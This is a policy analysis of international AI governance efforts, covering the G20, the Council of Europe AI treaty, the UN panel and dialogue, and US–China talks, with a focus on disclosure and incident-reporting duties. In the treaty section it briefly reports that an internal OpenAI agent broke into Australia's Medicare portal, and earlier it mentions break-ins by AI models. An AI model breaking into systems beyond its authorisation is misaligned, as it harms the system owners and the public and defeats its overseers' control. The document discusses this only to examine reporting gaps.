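A specific duty gives more members a reason to object, and under consensus one objection is enough to block it. If a G20 member proposed the invented clause on break-ins by AI models, the United States would probably reject the fine for failing to report, because it keeps its own access scheme voluntary. China might object to sending reports to a country that restricts its access to chips. Members without AI developers might ask who would pay for an institute to read the reports. The chair could get them all to agree by deleting the fine, the deadline and the recipient in turn, until the text only encouraged "appropriate" exchanges of information, which no member would block because it wouldn't require them to give up anything.

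Ministers also want to reach an agreement. Lutnick complained that governments sometimes stay out of a consensus "to make a point", and a host facing that threat has good reason to drop anything they might object to, including its own demands. A ban on new oversight bodies would have been awkward for the European Union, which already has an AI Office, and for any member still deciding whether to create one.

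The need for consensus only partly explains the change since Bletchley, because governments' priorities also changed, even in small groups of allies. Shamir and Khullar (2025) found in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the G7 leaders' main AI text that year focused on prosperity and adoption, with little on the safety of frontier models. If consensus had been the only obstacle, the G7 should have continued the work of the Seoul summit.

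### Laws and institutes that followed

Defenders of the summits can point to what governments did afterwards. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley, and the institutes' network grew out of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that the countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. A team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full edition in January 2025, so governments that disagree about rules can at least start from the same account of the evidence.

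The Seoul commitments have had some influence on law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European code of practice requires its signatories to have one. Both turn a promise companies had already made into a duty. In February 2025, British ministers told Parliament that binding requirements for the most powerful AI systems would "build on the voluntary commitments" from Seoul, but nearly two years later Britain still has no such law.

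The evidence is strongest for the report on the science, because governments commissioned it at the summit. It is weaker for the institutes, because Sunak had announced Britain's days before Bletchley and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American one in a speech at the US embassy, outside the summit. Both governments might have created them anyway, though the summit gave them a deadline and a reason to act together. For the frameworks, companies' existing practice probably mattered as much as the Seoul text, because legislators can more easily require what most leading companies already do.

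This defence suits Bletchley and Seoul better than the Carolina Principles, because a later law can turn a promise to "publish a framework" into a duty, and the G20 text contains no similar promise. The 2019 principles may be the better precedent for the G20, because ministers still acknowledged them in Chapel Hill seven years later, under a host with very different views on regulation.

### The British plan for Miami and Manchester

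Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that AI would be the presidency's central subject. He hoped that members would agree on common rules for safe development that would give governments "the transparency and access we need", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. The AI Security Institute, which would supply much of the technical content, set out a more modest aim in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wanted to help the industry develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards, and was not seeking to impose requirements.

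Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control of AI systems, a requirement that developers be open about risks and report incidents, independent assessment of how well companies manage those risks, and public benefit from AI. He wants G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts them in November 2027.

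Incident reporting is a notable addition because neither the Seoul commitments nor the Carolina Principles include it. Burnham has so far specified only one of the seven elements of a reporting commitment, that developers would report. He has not said what would trigger a report, who would receive it or how soon. It is also unclear whether independent assessment would include access to unreleased models. Britain's institute lost such access for a time in 2026. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a great deal of work. A Labour MP complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

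Both comments come from Politico reporting summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. According to the same account, British officials planned to promote the four ideas in private conversations in Miami and did not expect a separate session on technology. Some officials envisage two stages. The first would be technical standards, many already under discussion or in development, that companies could largely supervise themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

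Companies have shown that they will support general principles. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of ten principles at Buckingham Palace at King Charles's invitation. The principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they are not meant to shape future regulation, so the companies' attendance is little evidence of how they would react to a reporting deadline.

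In early December, before the Miami summit, leaders had not yet formally adopted the Carolina Principles, and Burnham had not yet presented his ideas to them. He has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, but the G20's calendar leaves him little choice but to wait. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa (a leader's personal negotiator), told Politico that the sherpas' meetings in December or January and in March usually determine what leaders will try to agree. Britain therefore has until about March to find out whether Washington and Beijing would accept a duty to report incidents.

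## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights and is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI. Its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not single out frontier models, but it contains duties on transparency, testing and reporting. The negotiators finished it partly because they let each government decide how to apply it to private companies.

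### Who wrote the treaty

The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible. A second body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, held its first full meeting in April 2022 and completed the text in March 2024. All 46 member states had a vote. Eleven other states took part as observers, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024): Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry also attended. China, India and Russia were absent.

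The United States had no vote, but it and the European Commission dominated the talks, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025). The study is based partly on seven interviews, mostly with participants. The EU was still writing its AI Act and didn't want the treaty to conflict with it, so the Commission slowed the committee down until EU governments gave the Commission a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began in spring 2023 and lasted about a year.

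By then the committee had changed how it worked. Civil society observers had attended all the meetings for two years, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*. In January 2023 Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for a drafting group limited to governments, to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Citing anonymous sources, Euractiv also claimed that the committee never formally decided on this request, but that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded it in the minutes as decided. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* repeats this claim. CAIDP, an advocacy group that took part as an observer, cites the same reporting in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* to say that the American delegation also opposed publishing the first draft. The committee released a revised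 version in February 2023.

Observers could still speak in the full committee and comment on drafts, but they had little time to respond and could not easily consult their own members because the drafting group's papers were confidential. Officials told Hoxtell that positions had been leaking and that governments would speak more candidly in private. When the treaty opened for signature, Irish Tech News reported that the Council's Secretary General praised the "open and inclusive approach" to drafting it, which was a fair description of the full committee but not of the drafting group.

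Industry had less reason to object because the treaty would create no direct duties for companies. Those represented, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, realised this early on. Industry attendance fell considerably after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023.

### Whether to cover companies

The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default, with an option for governments to exempt them. The United States wanted to leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. The Biden administration could set rules for federal agencies and their contractors, but Congress had passed no general law on AI, and American negotiators did not want to make commitments they could not carry out. The Council had set a deadline of March 2024, but the committee's meeting that January ended in stalemate. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on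 Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies.

The compromise is in Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). A party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way consistent with the treaty's purpose and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures may be voluntary, so a party may not have to pass a law. A party can also amend its declaration at any time.

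Hoxtell describes this as a victory for the American position. No party may ignore the risks that companies create, so Hoxtell goes too far in writing at one point that the treaty excludes private-sector applications. But the treaty sets no minimum for "other appropriate measures", which makes it hard to say what would breach the duty to address these risks.

By late October 2026, three signatories had chosen how to cover companies under the treaty, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in a Dutch government treaty database. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it does not specify.

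The choice affects what a company has to disclose. Suppose Norway and Ukraine have both ratified the treaty, and an AI system rejects someone's loan application. If such a system could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires a party to ensure that the system is documented and that the applicant receives enough information to contest the decision. Norway would owe this to applicants at both private banks and public lenders. Ukraine would owe it only to people who apply to a public lender or to a company acting for the state. For private banks, Ukraine could rely on a voluntary code that calls for much less disclosure, and argue that it had complied. If the United States ever ratified, it could make the same argument about AI developers' voluntary promises.

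### What parties have to disclose

Six articles deal with disclosure, and most of them contain words that leave room for each government's judgment.

| Article | What a party has to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Have transparency and oversight requirements for AI systems, including ways to identify AI-generated content | The requirements must be "adequate" and fit the context |
| 14 | See that relevant information about certain systems is on record and reaches authorised bodies and, where appropriate, affected people | Each party judges which systems "significantly affect human rights" |
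| 15 | Have people told when they are dealing with an AI system | The party must only "seek to ensure" this, "as appropriate" |
| 16 | Require records of risks and impacts, and testing before first use | Testing applies only "where appropriate" |
| 24 | Report to the other parties on how it applies the treaty | The parties will choose the format later |
| 25 | Exchange information on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Again, only "as appropriate" |

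The explanatory report mentions stronger measures without requiring them. Transparency under Article 8 could extend to training methods and data sources, but governments have to balance it against trade secrets, national security and other interests. Testing under Article 16 "may include providing independent auditors with access to aspects of artificial intelligence systems", which is the closest the drafters came to evaluation access. The records may include public reports of harm, but a government can comply with the treaty without requiring either audits or public reports.

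Article 24 contains a firmer duty, requiring each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the governments that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. As with the G7's form for companies, no event triggers the report. It covers the steps a government has taken to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address risks from companies, so a complete report need not mention any specific AI system or accident. The treaty sets no penalty for a late or empty report. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and each must have an independent domestic body to check that it complies.

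Article 25 comes closer to incident reporting between states, because it covers risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. But unlike the EU's rules on serious incidents, it sets no threshold or deadline for notification. A government that did not disclose an accident could say that it had not considered exchanging information appropriate.

### Security and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, and national defence is outside the treaty altogether. On national security, the EU and the United States switched roles. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services to join. The European Commission couldn't agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping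 national security out of the AI Act and had given the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

The Americans would not accept binding rules for companies and the Europeans would not accept them for security services, in both cases because of domestic constraints, and the treaty accommodated both. Civil society groups obtained a condition that exempt security activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law. That law already applied to these activities, so the condition mostly stops governments from citing the treaty as an excuse for breaking that law.

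The treaty also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups had asked for clear duties at this stage, but governments feared that these would stifle innovation. An unreleased frontier model is therefore largely outside the treaty when government testers most want to see it. The duty to exchange information still applies to research, so a government that learned of a dangerous laboratory result would at least have to consider telling the other parties.

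The treaty would have been little help to Australia when an internal OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal in June 2026, even if both Australia and the United States had joined. It would not have obliged OpenAI to tell either government, so the United States would have had to learn of the breach on its own and then decide that a warning was appropriate. Australia took part in the drafting but has not signed.

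### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the treaty's 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe member states, and the others are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU signed for its 27 members, none of which is listed separately.

By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the treaty. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU completed its ratification in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

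The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. After the fifth ratification there is a three-month wait, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the fifth came on 20 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May 2027, and the first five parties would have until 1 May 2029 to report. The Council of Europe already lists the EU as a party, but no party has reported under Article 24, because until the treaty is in force no report is due and no conference exists to receive one.

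### Wide membership and weak duties

Critics thought governments had weakened the treaty too much in order to attract signatures. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, a letter from a large group of civil society organisations, had asked negotiators to cover public and private bodies equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence, but the negotiators did neither. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors" (quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*). The campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out would send a dangerous signal.

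Thomas Schneider, who chaired the committee, replied that effective rules had to be binding but flexible enough for governments to adapt them to their own legal systems. The explanatory report says the drafters expect governments that choose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach over time. North Macedonia's justice minister singled out this flexibility for praise when his country signed in May 2026, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Hoxtell sees a precedent in the Council's convention on cybercrime, which has lasted for decades and spread well beyond Europe because it relies on broad principles.

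The results so far support the critics. All five governments that had threatened to stay away signed the treaty, but none had ratified it by late October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU gave up little within its own borders, since the AI Act already covers companies there. The weaker duty matters most in countries without such a law, because a treaty could have added the most there.

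But a stricter treaty might not have done better. If the five governments had carried out their threat, it would have lost the United States and Britain at the start, along with any chance that a later government would ratify it. The Commission's proposal would also have let governments exempt their companies, so it was closer to the final text than one would expect from the quarrel. Its main advantage was that governments would have had to do so openly. The declarations were supposed to preserve some of that openness, but Ukraine's contains almost no information about what companies there will have to do.

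The parties could still correct this through their reports. Changing the treaty would require every party's acceptance, but the conference can decide what the reports must contain. Article 24 already requires details of what each government does about private companies, and the conference could ask governments to name each measure, say whether it is voluntary and show what companies have disclosed because of it. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so the first few governments to ratify will have a large say in how demanding the reports are. Hoxtell warns that strict requirements could discourage others from joining, the same argument that led to the compromise on companies.

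## The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations includes China, India and Russia, which took no part in writing the Council of Europe's treaty. It also includes the 118 countries that are missing from other international initiatives on AI, according to Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The UN has created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where governments, companies and others discuss AI, but neither can require anyone to disclose, test or report anything.

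The General Assembly decided to create the panel and the dialogue in September 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. Governments took another 11 months to agree on the details, which are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Forty experts serve on the panel for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or employer. The panel issues one summary report a year. The dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Both the panel and the dialogue are limited to non-military AI.

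### Five drafts

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. They issued a "zero draft" on 19 March 2025, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project on digital governance. They revised the draft four times before the Assembly adopted the final text.

| Version | Who would choose the panel | What the dialogue would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
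| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them elected by governments | A declaration by the General Assembly |
| Second revision | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Third revision | The same | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | The same | Consultations on "common understandings" |

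The first revision would have created a permanent body for governments, the "Plenary on AI". According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and elect half of the committee that chose the panel's members. The second revision did not include the plenary.

The drafters found it harder to decide what the dialogue should produce. The General Assembly's third revision provided for a resolution on AI governance, to be ready before the Compact's review. The fourth revision replaced this with "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration". Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second dialogue, in 2027, will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" as an input to the review. Governments could still agree on something specific in those consultations, but they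 are no longer committed to negotiating a text.

The panel's task also became narrower. Under the zero draft, the panel would have assessed AI's "capabilities" and identified "model biases", partly by "undertaking analysis". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked what "model biases" meant and wanted the panel to rely on existing research. The final text omits both terms and has the panel synthesise and analyse "existing research". This is what business had asked for, though some governments may have wanted it too.

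Other passages became stronger. The zero draft of the UN General Assembly resolution required candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest. The second revision only encouraged them to do so, but the final text restored the requirement. The second revision also covered developing countries' needs in two words, "capacity gaps", while the final text uses about 40 words and includes access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills. The resolution lists transparency as a subject for discussion but does not mention incident reporting or evaluation access.

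### The vote on the panel

The UN General Assembly's record shows that it adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States could have asked for a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded one on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

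The United States asked for a vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, for terms starting on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

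The result isolated the United States, but it does not show that all other countries were enthusiastic. Seventy-two of the 193 UN members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one panel member, a Russian nominee who, it said, had close links to Russian institutions and a role in managing a leading state-owned bank.

The American representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition in this century. Her objection about the UN's mandate would apply to any UN body on AI, and it resembles the American resistance to new oversight bodies in the G20. Her argument about competition concerns American interests. A country that expects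 AI to decide a strategic competition will be wary of any forum that might later ask its companies for information, even one that for now only summarises published research.

### Two days in Geneva

The first dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the programme. After an opening ceremony, the panel had an hour to present its report. Governments and other participants spoke in plenary, then split into sessions on AI's opportunities, the AI gap between countries, safety, and human rights. Speakers from the floor had to sign up in advance. The co-chairs were to take their ideas into account in a summary, and participants did not negotiate a text.

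Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in a way that preserves liberty. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) refers to the "absence of the United States" but then describes the country as outside the dialogue or peripheral to it. "Peripheral" is accurate, because the country with the most AI developers sent an adviser to a meeting that more than 60 ministers attended. The EU's speaker was also an official, but a much more senior one, the head of the European Commission's digital department.

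Attendance figures vary widely. At an event immediately after the Dialogue, the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries.

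The country figures are compatible, because 163 is "over 100" and some people may have come from countries that sent no delegation. The headcounts are harder to reconcile. The lowest may be an early count, and the highest may include people who registered but did not attend, or who were in Geneva for the two other digital conferences that week. CADE's figures are probably the most reliable, since they accompanied the official summary. They also imply that about 30 of the 193 UN members sent no delegation, although all could attend.

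The co-chairs' summary was late, judging by CADE's headline. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists: AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access; gaps in computing power, skills and institutions persist and need investment; human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions transparency, testing or incidents.

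Participants did discuss these subjects. In the safety session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the co-chair from Costa Rica said the world had enough AI principles and needed a common way to prove that people were applying them. She wanted countries to make progress before the 2027 dialogue on shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, incident reporting that works across borders, and evaluation methods for many languages. She said countries could later recognise each other's tests and audits. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, called for companies to disclose more and for independent evaluators who could interpret what they disclosed.

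A speaker from Infosys, an Indian technology company, argued that shared terminology would not be enough. His firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks. He said that "transparency" in an international standard means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means that the company must be able to produce evidence such as system logs. Two governments could therefore promise each other "transparency" and expect different things. He wanted somebody to match the rulebooks requirement by requirement. Japan had begun similar work with Southeast Asian countries, comparing the G7's Hiroshima framework with a regional one, and its representative reported many more similarities than gaps.

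This work suits technical negotiators, but the dialogue did not instruct anyone to do it. No one else has yet accepted a deadline for Costa Rica's proposal, and no one has to report on its progress in 2027.

### Compute and skills in return for duties

Six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. The submissions represent only those who chose to write in, and Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Still, the governments' ranking is consistent with what they had said for a year. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of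 developing countries, and warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on capacity-building.

These priorities suggest an exchange in which developing countries would accept common rules on disclosure, testing and incidents, and countries and companies with plenty of compute would provide computing time, training and money. Camelli and de Mooij of New York University proposed such a package in January 2026. Some of its annexes would set minimum disclosure requirements and a common way of evaluating frontier models. Another would cover regional training hubs, shared compute and a voluntary fund. Because the duties and benefits would be in one framework, a government could refuse the duties until it saw what it would get in return.

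The panel estimates that countries other than the United States and China share only about 10% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, which makes compute worth bargaining for. Costa Rica's co-chair added that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. In her view, concentrating infrastructure also concentrates evidence, because those with the most compute have more influence over which risks people measure and in which languages. Having a data centre at home would not necessarily make a country independent. Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU finding that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. US export controls also restrict who can buy the chips.

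But the exchange is lopsided. Rich countries usually pay poorer ones to take on a costly duty. Here the most expensive duties would fall on developers, most of them American or Chinese, and the US and China would also have to supply much of the compute. Developing countries could offer consistent rules across their markets, reports of harm from places where developers have few staff, and the legitimacy of a universal agreement. The rules and reports are useful to a company that sells worldwide, but legitimacy has little value to a US government that thinks the UN should have no role in this field.

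A smaller exchange might work better. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, reported from the dialogue that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. Urvashi Aneja, who spoke at the dialogue, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides". Training a few officials to test a model in local languages or handle an incident report costs far less than a data centre. The training would also give developers and other governments information they now lack, so it would serve both governments that put capacity first and groups that put safety first.

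Many governments would consider this too little. The resolution mentions high-performance computing, and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The UN has little money of its own to offer. Camelli and de Mooij note that the dialogue received no new funds from the UN's regular budget, so even the dialogue depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

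### Evidence without recommendations

The Secretary-General chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their first report made no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues say this was deliberate, because the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. They also had little choice, because the resolution asks for a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

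There is a good case for this restraint. The United States had already accused the UN of trying to regulate AI, and a list of recommendations would have supported the accusation. If the AI panel began telling governments what to do, they would probably also demand a say in what it wrote, as they have in the UN's climate panel. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments review the climate panel's drafts and approve its summaries. That gives them a stake in the results, but each round of reports takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel reports every year and needs no government's approval.

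The disadvantage is that nobody in the UN process has the job of proposing a duty. The panel supplies evidence to a dialogue that involves no negotiation, at least until the consultations of 2027. This is awkward because the panel argues in its own report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Aneja and Gupta go further and say that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, and that the difficulty is getting anyone to act. They therefore want the dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and help regulators set up incident reporting.

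A planned brief on how well different governance instruments work could help without breaking the panel's rule. It might compare what regulators learn under a 24-hour reporting deadline with what they learn under a 15-day one, and leave the choice to governments.

Critics also question the panel's independence. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors wrote in the title of an 8 July Tech Policy Press article that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence" (listed by Tanner and colleagues). Dignum had moderated a discussion at the dialogue the day before. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Members must disclose such interests, but the resolution does not disqualify anyone for having them.

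According to Oweke, developing countries wanted some role in the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Their compromise left the panel without rules of procedure, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules and then apply them. Britain asked the members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement. The panel should answer, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether it left out a finding for lack of evidence or because somebody objected.

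The panel's dependence on published research is a bigger threat to its independence than the four company employees among its 40 members, who cannot outvote the other 36. Companies fund much of that research, as Oweke notes, and they hold most of the information about unreleased models and incidents during internal use. The resolution gives the panel no right to see this information. A binding transparency commitment would therefore strengthen the panel's independence more than replacing a few members.

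### The Barbados summit and China's new organisation

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework to manage AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He wanted countries to use common terms and comparable assessments, share lessons from serious incidents, and get better at testing AI in local conditions. He also said a UN-supported training network now had 27 centres in five regions, and that he had proposed a global fund for capacity-building.

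Guterres put incidents, testing and capacity-building on the same agenda, similar to the smaller exchange described above. His proposal on incidents was modest, because governments can share lessons months after an accident, without a notification threshold or deadline, and may omit the company's name and the technical details. WAM's account mentions no commitments by participating governments and no money for the fund.

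China is building an alternative outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. China presents the organisation as a way for countries to build their own AI capabilities and narrow the "intelligence gap". At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.

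Participants in an off-the-record discussion that Brookings helped to organise noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. They considered the organisation more about optics than clear commitments, and thought China had done more for capacity-building by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Developing countries can download and adapt these models without signing an agreement.

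That weakens the UN exchange even if the new organisation achieves little. If a government can get models and training from China without accepting a duty to report incidents, a similar UN offer that includes the duty is less attractive. American initiatives create the same problem. Thirty-four countries joined the United States in a statement on AI opportunities at the Pax Silica summit in June, and many of them mainly want assurance that they will keep their access to American models. China speaks alongside the developing countries at the UN and, when the Assembly appointed the panel, urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". China can press for capacity-building at the UN while also providing it on its own terms.

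The participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

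## The US–China talks in Geneva, 2024

US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The talks were bilateral, so no other government had to agree and there was no text to put to a vote. They produced no commitments on transparency, testing or incidents, and the second round that the two governments later agreed to hold never took place.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised the talks on 15 November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. The Chinese statement was vaguer. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) noted that it listed AI beside subjects such as counter-narcotics, on which the two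 countries should cooperate through new or existing channels. The leaders also argued about chips at the summit. Xi pressed Biden to lift export controls, while Biden insisted on keeping advanced American technology from being used against the United States.

The two governments took six months to arrange a meeting. In April 2024 their foreign ministers agreed to hold it, and each side described its agenda on the eve of the talks. The American officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI, how each country dealt with them at home, and international governance. They were not seeking a joint statement, ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The Chinese agenda, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold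 first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could include chips.

Hass blames the two sides' different expectations of the agenda, but at least one of those differences seems to have been expected. American officials ruled out a concession in their briefing before the talks, which officials seldom do unless they expect someone to ask for it. Both governments seem to have gone to Geneva knowing that they disagreed about the agenda.

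### The two delegations

The official accounts agree on who took part. The table draws on the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, translated in full.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
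| Foreign policy and security | White House, State Department | Foreign Ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Technology, industry and the economy | Commerce Department | Ministry of Science and Technology, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission |
| Defence | None listed | None listed |

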